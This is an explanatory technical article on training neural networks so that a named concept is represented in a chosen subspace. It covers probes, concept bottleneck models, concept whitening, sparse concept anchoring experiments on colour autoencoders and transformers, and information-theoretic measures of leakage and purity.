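# Localising a learned concept in a chosen subspace of neural network representations

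## What it means to give a concept a place in a network

Concept localisation means training a neural network so that a property people can name is represented in a part of the network's internal state that its designers chose beforehand. The property might be whether a text mentions a country, or whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur. Most research on the insides of neural networks instead starts with a network trained for a task and searches for where the property ended up. Choosing the place first lets engineers know in advance where to read, change or delete the property. Establishing whether the property is really there, and whether it is also somewhere else, is harder than a first test suggests.

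### Representations, probes and interventions

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Together they form a vector, written Z, which is the *representation* of the input at that layer. The layers that compute Z make up the *encoder*. The *readout* computes an output from Z, and is usually the network's remaining layers but sometimes a separate classifier trained on Z later.

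Each position in the vector is a coordinate. A *subspace* is the part of the representation you can reach by combining a few directions. In the simplest case, those directions are coordinates, say the first five out of several hundred. The designer sets aside a *chosen subspace* for a concept, and the rest of the representation is its *complement*. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, treat a *concept* as the possible outcomes of a random variable. We call this variable C. It equals 1 if the text mentions a country and 0 otherwise, and it is random only in that texts vary.

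Researchers usually use a *probe* to find out what a representation contains. They freeze the network, run many labelled inputs through it and train a small classifier, often a linear one, to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the activations contained that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, since a better classifier might have found it. A probe also leaves the network unchanged, whereas in an *intervention* the researcher overwrites chosen activations, runs the readout on the altered vector and compares the new output with the old one.

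*Mutual information* measures how much information one variable contains about another. I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces your uncertainty about B, on average. It equals H(B) − H(B|A), where H(B) is your uncertainty about B before you know A and H(B|A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so an exact record of the toss carries one bit about it and an unrelated toss carries none. A record that is wrong 11% of the time carries only about half a bit, even though it is 89% accurate. The conditional version, I(A;B|C), measures how much A adds about B once you know C. Researchers generally cannot compute these quantities exactly for a real network, so they estimate them, often by training classifiers.

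### Finding a location and choosing one

Searching trained networks for concepts became a field of its own before assigning concepts a place did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the peak of probing to between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued what they could read from trained networks, from parts of speech to sentence length. Two papers from 2020 are the starting points for assigning concepts a place. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) matched each neuron of one layer to a labelled concept, and *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) rotated a layer's axes until they lined up with concepts. Koh and colleagues trace the bottleneck idea to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals, which ordinary networks soon overtook in accuracy.

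One reason to choose where a network represents a concept is that ordinary training may not keep it in one place. An objective that rewards only correct predictions does nothing to keep a concept together, and Chen and colleagues point out that the information could be scattered across the network. They also describe a problem with some search methods, which represent a concept by the direction from the origin to the activations of its examples. If all of a layer's activations lie far from the origin, the directions for "airplane" and "bed" are almost parallel, although the two concepts have little in common.

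Searches can also give different answers about the same network. Naowarat and colleagues gave BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector, short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They estimated a gender subspace in two ways, once from the weights of a linear classifier and once with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Gender was as easy to read from either subspace as from the whole representation. But they could still read gender from the complement of the classifier's subspace, while the complement of the LEACE subspace held almost none. So BERT has no single place for gender that a search could uncover. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features, have a similar problem. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, cites comparisons in which only a fraction of the features came back after retraining with a different random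 seed.

The practical argument is that removing a concept requires knowing where to edit, and a location found by searching a trained network may be a poor guide. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores activations bit by bit to see which ones bring a fact back. Adding the tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance in editing success. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) trained language models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times so that the models memorised them. Removing the neurons that two standard methods identified as responsible tended either to leave much of the memorised text in place or to damage the model's general ability, and natural stories were harder to remove than random strings. Memorised text is narrower than a concept,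 but a concept that shares parts of the network with everything else is presumably also hard to remove.

Fixing a concept's location in advance removes the need to search for it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tied the colour red to the first coordinate of a small network that compresses and reconstructs colours, and kept other colours off it. To delete red, they set the weights into and out of that coordinate to zero. This made red unrecognisable but did no measurable damage to lime, purple or grey. Some evidence suggests that reserving a place for a concept also makes it easier to read. On photographs of birds, a linear probe on an ordinary network misidentified 9.3% of attributes such as wing colour, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for the coordinates that Koh and colleagues dedicated to those attributes.

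All this requires labels. The bird data set needs values for 112 attributes, and the amount of labelling grows quickly at the scale of language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) built an automatic annotator for their model Steerling-8B, with a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and ran it over more than a trillion tokens of text. Labels on fewer than 0.1% of examples were enough for Fraser and Wielopolski, but their network reconstructs colours, which is a very easy case, and they expect language to need more.

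The effect on performance varies. On knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues' networks predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network. On birds, they misidentified 19.9 to 24.3% of species, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute, and that the penalty stays fixed as models grow. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved weights for a topic, whereas the other methods reserve activations. This slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%.

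Shani warns that fixing concepts too early may prevent the network from learning distinctions it otherwise would. Storing a concept in a chosen place also does not ensure that it can be removed cleanly. When Ghosal and colleagues forced repeated text into designated neurons, deleting those neurons still hurt the model, because the other neurons had adapted to them during training.

### Presence, purity, exclusivity and use

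Suppose a designer reserves a coordinate for a concept, trains the network and runs a probe that scores 100%. This establishes *presence*, meaning that the concept can be recovered from the chosen subspace. Papers often call such a code "sufficient". The probe score does not show whether three other conditions hold.

The second condition is *purity*, which holds when the chosen subspace carries nothing but the concept, so that the code is also "minimal". Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the difference as one between encoding *all* of the concept and encoding *only* the concept. Training a coordinate to predict its label secures the first at best. In the worst case, they observe, the coordinate could encode the entire input and still satisfy that objective. The usual name for the surplus is *leakage*, and for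 the unlabelled properties behind it, *nuisances*. (Naowarat and colleagues apply "leakage" to a different fault, a concept that remains readable outside its subspace.)

*Exclusivity* means that the complement should contain no information about the concept beyond what correlated properties already imply. Real data makes this exception necessary. A text that mentions Paris very likely mentions France, so a complement that encodes cities will always contain some information about countries, and no method could remove it without also losing the information about cities.

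The last condition, *use*, holds when the network's output depends on the concept through the chosen subspace. The other three conditions describe what the representation contains. Use also involves the readout, so measuring Z alone cannot show whether it holds.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these can hold separately. Its input X consists of two independent fair bits, a concept c and a nuisance n. Its representation has two coordinates, z1 and z2, with z1 reserved for c. The target output is c. Here are four versions of the network.

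| Version | z1 | z2 | Output | Presence | Purity | Exclusivity | Use | Probe for c on z1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | c | n | z1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| Impure | c + 0.1n | n | 1 if z1 > 0.5, else 0 | yes | no | yes | yes | 100% |
| Copied | c | c | z1 | yes | yes | no | yes | 100% |
| Bypassed | c | c | z2 | yes | yes | no | no | 100% |

All four versions give the right output on every input, and the probe cannot tell them apart.

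In the impure version, z1 takes the values 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. A threshold at 0.5 recovers c without error, which is all the probe measures. But the four values also determine n, so I(Z1;X|C) is 1 bit, all of the nuisance information, compared with 0 bits in the clean version. A later layer could recover n exactly from this coordinate, though it is labelled only as c, by rounding z1 to the nearest whole number, subtracting the result from z1 and multiplying the remainder by ten. A probe for n might well miss this, because a single threshold scores at most 75% and a score of 100% requires three thresholds.

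The copied version also looks sound under intervention. Setting z1 to 0 makes the output 0 for every input, as though the concept were gone. But the concept is still in z2, where I(Z2;C) is 1 bit, and a little retraining of the readout would bring it back. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to steer the output, but setting z1 to 0 is not enough for someone who wants to remove the concept permanently.

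In the bypassed version, setting z1 to 0 changes nothing. Koh and colleagues mention a common design that behaves the same way, in which a network predicts concepts and target from the same features along separate branches. Overwriting its concept prediction does not change the target prediction.

The bypassed version fails on both use and exclusivity, but use can also fail by itself. If the clean version is changed to output n, which it reads from z2, then z1 still contains the concept and nothing else, and the concept is found nowhere else, but no output depends on it. Once presence holds, the other three conditions can hold or fail in any combination. Use requires at least some presence, however, because no readout can get c from z1 if z1 is always 0.

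Networks trained on real text can also contain information that they do not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of encoders, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from the resulting representations with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did about as well on encoders trained on an equally large mixed sample. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with, since accuracy dropped to little more than 60% when they started with random vectors.

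## Tying labelled examples to chosen coordinates

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. The most direct way to put a concept in a chosen coordinate is to add a term to this loss that shrinks as the coordinate gets better at predicting the concept's label. Training then adjusts the encoder to lower the sum of the two.

### Predicting the label from one coordinate

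Take a concept with labels c = 1 and c = 0, and reserve coordinate z1 for it. The logistic function turns z1 into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z1)), and the concept loss compares that probability with the label:

L = −c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p)

If a text mentions a country, a z1 of 2 gives a p of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a z1 of −2 gives a p of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13. The slope of L with respect to z1 is p − c, so training raises z1 on texts that mention a country and lowers it on texts that do not. The slope with respect to every other coordinate is zero, so the loss does nothing to remove a second copy of the concept from the complement.

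The concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues avoids this problem because it has no complement. Its encoder outputs one number for each labelled concept, and the readout receives only those numbers. Each concept has its own loss, with squared error for graded measurements such as the narrowing of a knee joint, and the total concept loss is the sum of these. Designers can train the encoder and readout one after the other, or together with a weight that sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the task loss.

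This method requires a label for every concept on every training example. A useful property that nobody labelled can affect the output only if the labelled coordinates encode it, and the concept loss does not prevent this.

### Concept whitening

Chen and colleagues instead rearranged an existing layer by replacing batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, with their own module. The module learns from a separate set of example images for each concept, so the main data set needs no concept labels.

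The module first *whitens* the activations by subtracting their mean μ and multiplying by a matrix W chosen so that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of how the coordinates vary together. Every coordinate then has variance 1, and no two are correlated. Without whitening, unrelated concepts can lie in similar directions when the cloud of activations is long and thin, even if it is centred on the origin. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the examples of two concepts centre on (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The directions to the two centres are 28° apart. Whitening shrinks the cloud along its length and stretches it across its width, which increases the angle to 74°.

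The second step is a rotation. The module looks for perpendicular axes q1, q2 and so on, one for each concept, that maximise

Σj (average of qj · ψ(z) over the examples of concept j),

where ψ(z) is the whitened activation vector. With a single concept, the best axis simply points at the average of its examples. With several, the axes have to compromise, because they must stay at right angles. Rotating does not undo the whitening, since a round cloud stays round however you turn it.

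Chen and colleagues report accuracy on par with the original image classifiers after at most one extra pass through the training data. But an axis can represent only what its layer can compute. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis picked out white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and the "bed" axis picked out warm colours.

Whitening does not guarantee exclusivity either, because uncorrelated coordinates can still carry information about each other. For example, if z1 is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and z2 is its square, their correlation is zero, but z1 determines z2.

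### Anchoring a concept with few labels

Fraser and Wielopolski wanted to use very few labels to fix where a handful of concepts are represented, and let training determine the rest of the representation. They tested their method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, on an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. Each input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. The encoder turns it into four or five numbers, and the decoder, the readout here, turns these back into a colour. The task loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

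The network divides the representation by its length before passing it to the decoder. Every vector z then has length 1, so only its direction carries information. The dot product of two of these vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.

A *separation* term applies to all examples and stops them from bunching together. It is the average of (zi · zj)^100 over all pairs in a training batch. Because the exponent is large, only close neighbours add much to the penalty. A pair 5° apart contributes 0.68, a pair 10° apart contributes 0.22, and a pair 20° apart contributes only 0.002.

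The terms that position concepts come in attractive and repulsive versions:

| Term | Penalty | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − z·v | labelled examples |
| Subspace | sum of zi² over coordinates outside the chosen set | labelled examples |
| Anti-anchor | z·v if positive, otherwise 0 | all examples |
| Anti-subspace | sum of zi² over coordinates in the chosen set | all examples |

In the anchor term, v is the direction chosen for the concept. For red it is the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0), so the penalty is 1 − z1. The penalty is 0 for a colour on the anchor, 1 for a colour at right angles to it and 2 for a colour on the opposite side. Unlike the loss in a bottleneck model, the penalty has no part for examples without the concept, because labels are so rare that an unlabelled colour may well be red. Green stays away from the anchor mainly because the decoder could not otherwise distinguish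 it from red.

Some concepts need more than one direction. Hues, for example, form a circle, from red through green and blue back to red. The subspace term draws vivid colours towards the first two coordinates by penalising z3² + z4². It does not fix each hue's position on the circle, which the network learns during training.

The repulsive terms keep a coordinate clear for its concept. They need no labels, but they push red examples away from red's coordinate along with all the others. For a labelled red example, an anchor term and an anti-subspace term of equal weight add up to (1 − z1) + z1², which is smallest at z1 = 0.5, so red would settle 60° from its anchor. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore varied the weights during the 1,500 training steps. Repulsion was strongest at the start, the anchor term dominated from around step 200, and repulsion was close to zero by step 750. They could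 not find fixed weights that worked well, even in the experiments without repulsion.

### Projecting red out and deleting it

Each main experiment trained 60 networks that differed only in their random seed. Pure red was labelled 8% of the times it appeared. The chance fell steeply for other colours, to 0.8% for orange and 0.03% for yellow. On average, a network's training data included about 83 "red" labels among 96,064 samples, or 0.09%. But the samples were drawn repeatedly from only 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times and pure red alone received around 15 labels. The method works with noisy and intermittent labels, but the experiment does not show that it would find a concept whose examples are nearly all different.

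Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. *Projection* (their term is suppression) subtracts the part of the activation vector that points along v:

z′ = z − (z·v)v

It acts while the network runs and leaves the weights alone. If red sits exactly on its anchor, then z = v and nothing is left after the subtraction. The decoder receives a vector of zeros and can only output a default colour. On the assumption that the default is mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error for pure red, (1, 0, 0), should be

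[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 1/4.

The measured error was 0.284, and red came out dark grey.

*Deletion* (weight ablation), the permanent zeroing of the red coordinate's weights, takes effect before the network normalises the vector, and this changes the outcome. Suppose the encoder outputs (5, 0.1, −0.05, 0.02) for red. After normalisation that is almost exactly the anchor. With the first number gone, the remainder has a length of only 0.11, and normalising stretches it to (0, 0.88, −0.44, 0.18). Tiny leftovers now decide which colour the decoder produces. If that colour (r, g, b) is equally likely to be anywhere in the range of possible colours, the expected error is

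E[(1 − r)² + g² + b²] / 3 = (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/3,

because the average square of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/3. The measured error was 0.343.

The values that Fraser and Wielopolski call theoretical bounds are predictions that depend on what the decoder does with an input it has never seen. Projection in the network they built for deletion gave an error of 0.213, below the supposed bound. This is also below 2/9, the smallest error that any shade of grey can give, so that decoder's default output was not grey. The value 1/3 is an average over many possible colours, but a single network turns red into one particular colour. A network that always turned red into black would also have an error of exactly 1/3. The measurements show that red was gone from the output, but their closeness to the predictions is weak evidence for the explanation behind those predictions.

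Projection removes a component of length cos θ from a colour at angle θ to the anchor. If the decoder responds roughly in proportion to the length removed, the squared error should grow with cos² θ. Orange's error was 54% of red's, which would put orange about 43° from the anchor. Across all of Fraser and Wielopolski's test colours, the square of a hand-built measure of similarity to red accounted for 99% of the variation in error (R² = 0.99). For deletion, the cube of the similarity fitted best, but they had not derived the cube beforehand and offer only a tentative explanation.

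### Why deletion damaged cyan

Deleting red from the first network also destroyed cyan. The table lists the error for each colour after each intervention, using results from the notebooks *Experiment 2.4.1* (attraction only) and *Experiment 2.9.1* (attraction and repulsion). Without intervention, all these errors are 0.001 or less.

| Colour | Projection, attraction only | Deletion, attraction only | Deletion, with repulsion |
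|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Magenta | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| Green | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Blue | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.001 | 0.342 | 0.000 |
| Grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Cyan, (0, 1, 1), is the opposite of red, and the network placed it at the opposite end of red's axis, near (−1, 0, 0, 0). The anchor loss did not discourage this. The coordinate therefore ran from cyan to red, and deleting it removed both ends. The deletion damaged teal and azure, the neighbours of cyan, about as much as orange and pink, the neighbours of red.

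Projection left cyan unchanged only because the experiments used a one-sided version, which acts on a vector only if it lies within 90° of red. The plain formula would have reduced cyan to zeros as well. So one-sided projection can be selective even when purity fails, provided that nothing else lies at the same end of the axis as the concept and its neighbours.

*Experiment 2.8*, a single early run, used an anti-anchor term at (−1, 0, 0, 0) to keep colours away from the pole opposite red. Deleting red then left cyan intact but damaged many other colours. Greys came out far too bright, and the median error rose from 0.00001 to 0.044. The anti-anchor term does not penalise colours with positive z1, so pinks, greys and greens had moved into red's half of the sphere.

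*Experiment 2.9* next kept greyish colours off the first two coordinates and gave the network another hidden layer and a fifth dimension. The damage was then largely confined to red and its neighbours. The extra dimension probably helped because colours vary in three independent ways. In four dimensions, the points on the sphere with z1 = 0 form an ordinary spherical surface, where position varies in only two ways, so the colours other than red cannot all fit there without overlapping. In five dimensions, position on the corresponding surface varies in three ways, which is just enough.

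The published version replaced the special treatment of greys with an anti-subspace term on all colours, which penalises both positive and negative values of z1 through z1². Deletion then left cyan, teal and azure intact but still considerably degraded orange and pink, which the paper's summary table omits. Whether this degradation counts as collateral damage depends on whether "red" means one colour or a quality that orange has in part.

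In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two coordinates. Repulsion was unnecessary because the concept already included both ends of its axes. Deleting both coordinates raised errors by 0.16 to 0.33 for the four vivid colours they list, including red and cyan, but did not affect black, grey and white.

Repulsion improves purity more than exclusivity. On a unit sphere the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so anyone who knows the other coordinates can calculate the magnitude of z1. Deletion hides this because the network normalises the remaining coordinates, but before normalisation the vector for red is still unusually short. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that such traces might reveal a removed capability or help someone restore it, but they leave open whether a practical attack would work.

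### Variation between runs

The errors above come from selected networks. In each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski kept the runs that no other run beat on every criterion, then chose the one whose errors best followed the similarity formula. They therefore selected networks using the same score they report, and their R² values of 0.99 for projection and 0.98 for deletion are the best of 60 runs.

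Projection was consistent across all 60 runs, with a mean R² of 0.95, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a lowest value of 0.88 (*Experiment 2.4.1*). Deletion varied more, averaging 0.86 ± 0.15. Its worst run scored 0.06 (*Experiment 2.9.1*), which means that run's errors were almost unrelated to similarity to red. Training a network this small 60 times takes little compute, but training a large language model 60 times to keep the best one would be impractical.

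The main suspected cause is the normalisation step, which turns small leftovers into an arbitrary colour. Fraser has since found a remedy, according to Manifund's *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, a funding page with progress reports on the follow-up project. The large differences between seeds disappear if the person deleting red also specifies what red should turn into. This seems plausible, since the leftovers then no longer determine the result, but it means deletion involves more than setting weights to zero.

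The small size of the representation also limits the results. A four-dimensional unit vector can vary in three independent ways, as many as a colour can, and a five-dimensional one can vary in four, one more than needed. The network therefore had hardly any room for a second copy of red, so deleting one coordinate was enough to remove it. A language model's representation has thousands of dimensions. Random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular, so unrelated concepts would interfere less with an anchor, but the model would also have plenty of room for copies of the anchored concept.

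### Anchoring in transformers

Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer adds its output to this vector, called the *residual stream*, so information can pass a layer unchanged. If designers anchored red at only one layer, the network might still carry red past it in other coordinates. Fraser and Wielopolski identified this bypass as an open question.

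Fraser has since anchored red in a transformer with four layers and 64 dimensions. The model learned to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple", using 216 colours. Fraser applied the anchor throughout the residual stream, and the labels showed only that an equation contained red, not where. Manifund describes six experiments whose methods and hypotheses Fraser fixed in advance.

Probes found red along the chosen direction, and the model mixed colours about as accurately as before. With attraction alone, the other colours drifted towards the anchor along with red, as they had in the autoencoder. An anti-subspace term reduced this drift, most effectively when it stayed strong for longer.

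With these vague labels, pulling every token of a labelled equation towards the anchor would also pull "blue", "+" and "=". Fraser instead combined the tokens' anchor losses with a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the token already nearest the anchor. The pull then settled on the red colour word, whichever side of the plus sign it was on. Final tests showed that the anchor's weight could stay constant after all. The repulsive term still needed its schedule, because a constant weight with the same total effect lost the gradation from red to less red colours.

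These results show that red is present in the anchored direction in a transformer, but they don't show whether the model can bypass that direction. Anchoring every layer prevents the model from carrying red through an unanchored layer, but a copy could still sit in other coordinates of the same vector. Attention, which moves information between tokens, could also fetch red from another position. Testing this requires removing the anchored direction and checking whether the model can still complete equations with red in them. As of the latest update, from about August 2026, Fraser had not done this. The project's code repository, *SCA2*, lists it among the next steps, along with anchoring an operation such as addition. A later test would check whether a model that can no longer complete an equation can still judge whether a given answer is right.

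A model can satisfy a geometric constraint and stay accurate while computing its answers in a very strange way. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes a transformer trained with a different constraint, which pushed its activations at every layer towards the direction of its final prediction. The activations came within about 13° of that direction, and the model performed almost as well as an unconstrained one. But at every layer the feed-forward part added an enormous contribution towards the answer, and attention added one nearly as large against it. These contributions totalled +9,103 and −8,113, and the answer was the small difference between them. The experiment involved no labelled concepts, but it gives some reason for caution here, because neither a probe along the chosen direction nor an accuracy score would have revealed the strange computation.

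## Limiting what the chosen coordinates can carry

The logistic loss does little to stop a concept's coordinate from carrying other information. For a text that mentions a country, the loss is 0.018 when z1 is 4 and 0.002 when z1 is 6, so an encoder can move z1 anywhere between those values with little change in the loss. It could use that range to record the text's length or, with unlimited precision, to encode the entire text in the decimal places of z1.

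Training the encoder and readout together rewards storing extra information in the concept coordinates whenever the labelled concepts don't fully determine the target. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. Training can then encode information about spread in the coordinate for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade will overwrite that information too.

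Leakage can fail to show up in accuracy scores at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, giving the concept loss ten times more weight in one than in the other. Both models predicted the concepts and the target with an accuracy of 1.000. When the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, the model with the heavier concept loss did as well as a readout trained on true values. The other model fell 67 percentage points short because its readout depended on information that the true values did not contain. A heavier concept loss generally reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and models with a weight above about 10 often failed to learn the task.

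A cruder remedy is to round each coordinate to 0 or 1. A rounded coordinate that always matches its label carries no other information. But if it is wrong 5% of the time, the errors can depend on other properties of the input and carry up to 0.29 bits. Over the 112 attributes of the bird data set, that adds up to as much as 32 bits, and fewer than 8 are enough to identify one of 200 species. Parisini and colleagues count rounded models as free of leakage, but they also train the readout separately on true labels, so it never learns to use the errors.

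### Leakage about other concepts and about the task

Let Zi be the code for concept i, meaning the activations in its reserved coordinates. Ci is the concept's true label and Y is the target. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when the code for one concept reveals more about another concept than the first concept's label does:

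I(Zi;Cj) > I(Ci;Cj)

*Task leakage* is the same comparison for the target:

I(Zi;Y) > I(Ci;Y)

As with exclusivity, the right-hand sides allow for correlated properties, such as black wings and a black tail.

In the impure version of the toy network from the first section, the coordinate for c holds c + 0.1n. Suppose the target is 1 if either c or n is 1. The label c carries 0.31 bits about this target, whereas the impure coordinate determines it and so carries all 0.81 bits. The task leakage is the difference, 0.5 bits. If n also had a label, there would be inter-concept leakage too, because the coordinate for c carries one bit about n and the label c carries none.

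Comparing totals can understate leakage, because a code may lose information about its concept while gaining something else. Suppose the target is the pair (c, n) and the coordinate reserved for c holds n instead. The coordinate carries one bit about the target, exactly as much as the label c does, so the inequality detects nothing. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by asking how much the code adds once the label is known. For a single concept, that quantity is

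I(Zi;Y|Ci) = I(Zi;Y) − I(Ci;Y) + I(Ci;Y|Zi).

The last term is the information about the label that the code has lost. It is zero when the code determines the label, and the two definitions then agree. In the example, this term and the leakage are both one bit.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes task leakage in a third, easily confused sense, as I(Y;X|C) > 0, where X is the input. This condition holds whenever the labels leave out something relevant to the target. The quantity I(Y;X|C) does not depend on the code, so it measures the incentive to leak and is the same for every network trained on the data.

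Neither of Espinosa Zarlenga's inequalities fully captures purity. Purity requires I(Zi;X|Ci) = 0, which rules out both forms of leakage and any other information about the input beyond the concept itself. If the task's target is c and no other concept is labelled, the coordinate c + 0.1n leaks nothing about the task or other concepts, but it is still impure because it carries n.

### The information bottleneck

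A standard way to limit what a representation carries is the *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. They looked for a representation Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y),

where β sets how much information about the target is worth keeping for each bit of information about the input. The ideal result keeps everything relevant to Y and discards the rest.

A training loss needs a version of this that a network can compute. The usual tool is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(p‖q), which measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q. It is the average of ln(p/q) over samples from p, and it is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Because it uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. The information a code carries about the input is

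I(Z;X) = average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where p(z|x) is the distribution of codes for one input and p(z) is the distribution over all inputs. The second is hard to calculate, so Alemi and colleagues, who brought the method to deep networks in 2017, used a *variational* approximation. It replaces p(z) with a simple distribution r(z), such as a standard normal one. The replacement can only increase the average, by exactly KL(p(z)‖r(z)), so the result is an upper bound, and a network that lowers it far enough must also lower the true information. For the other term, an ordinary classifier gives a lower bound, since I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) minus the classifier's average loss.

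For a concept's coordinates, the information worth keeping is about the label C. The chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of splitting what the code says about the input and label together:

I(Z;X,C) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;C|X)
I(Z;X,C) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C)

The encoder sees only the input, so once you know the input, the label tells you nothing more about the code. That makes I(Z;C|X) zero, and therefore

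I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C).

All the information the code carries about the input is either about the concept (presence) or surplus (a failure of purity). A penalty on I(Z;X) applies to both, whereas a penalty on I(Z;X|C) applies only to the surplus.

The table compares three possible coordinates for the toy network. The last two columns show I(Z;C) minus twice the penalty, so the highest score is best.

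| Coordinate | I(Z;C) | I(Z;X\|C) | I(Z;X) | Score, penalising all information | Score, penalising the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| c + 0.1n | 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

With a weight of 2, penalising all information makes an empty coordinate the best choice. A weight below 1 would make the clean coordinate win under either penalty, since

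I(Z;C) − βI(Z;X) = (1 − β)I(Z;C) − βI(Z;X|C).

The broader penalty can also produce a pure code, but it weakens the reward for representing the concept, so the designer has to keep its weight low enough. With the narrower penalty, the clean coordinate is optimal at any weight.

Ambiguous labels complicate the use of a purity penalty, which penalises surplus, the information a code carries about a text beyond its label. Suppose annotators disagree so much that any text could receive either label. The encoder produces the same distribution of codes for a text whichever label the annotators chose, but zero surplus requires that distribution to depend only on the label. Only a code that ignores the text meets both conditions. More commonly, a network might estimate that one text is 60% likely to mention a country and another 99%. If both texts are labelled 1, the difference between their codes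 counts as surplus. The penalty therefore discourages the network from using the coordinate to encode its confidence, which a user may well have wanted to see.

### Penalising only the surplus

For each concept j, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model of Almudévar and colleagues penalises I(Zj;X|Cj), the information that the code Zj carries about the input X beyond the concept label Cj. An ordinary bottleneck model predicts the label from the code. The minimal version adds a *representation head* that predicts the code from the label. If the label is enough to predict the code, the code contains no other information about the input.

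During training, the encoder computes a value fj(x) and adds random noise from a normal distribution with variance 1. The result is the code zj. The representation head turns the label into a value gj(cj), the centre of another normal distribution with variance 1, which is written q(zj|cj). The surplus then has the same kind of upper bound as before:

I(Zj;X|Cj) = average of KL(p(zj|x) ‖ p(zj|cj)) ≤ average of KL(p(zj|x) ‖ q(zj|cj)).

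For two normal distributions with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, so the penalty for one example is

(fj(x) − gj(cj))² / 2.

The complete loss adds this penalty, with a weight, to the task loss and the concept loss.

For a given label, the best value of gj is the average of fj over all examples with that label. The penalty therefore pulls each example towards the average for its label. Suppose that z1 is centred on 4 for half of the texts that mention a country and on 6 for the other half, depending on text length. The average is 5, so a text at 4 or 6 has a penalty of 0.5, whereas the logistic loss differs by 0.016 between those two values. Collapsing all texts onto a single point would also reduce the penalty to zero, but the concept loss prevents this by keeping the two labels apart.

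Koh and colleagues' squared error for graded measurements has nearly the same form, with gj fixed so that the target value is the measurement itself. That error already somewhat discouraged those coordinates from carrying other information. The problem is worse for yes-or-no concepts because the logistic loss has no target value.

If every coordinate in the layer belongs to a labelled concept and all of them are pure, exclusivity follows. The beak coordinate then carries no information about wings beyond what the beak label implies. Exclusivity does not follow in a network with an unlabelled complement, because the penalty does not apply to the complement.

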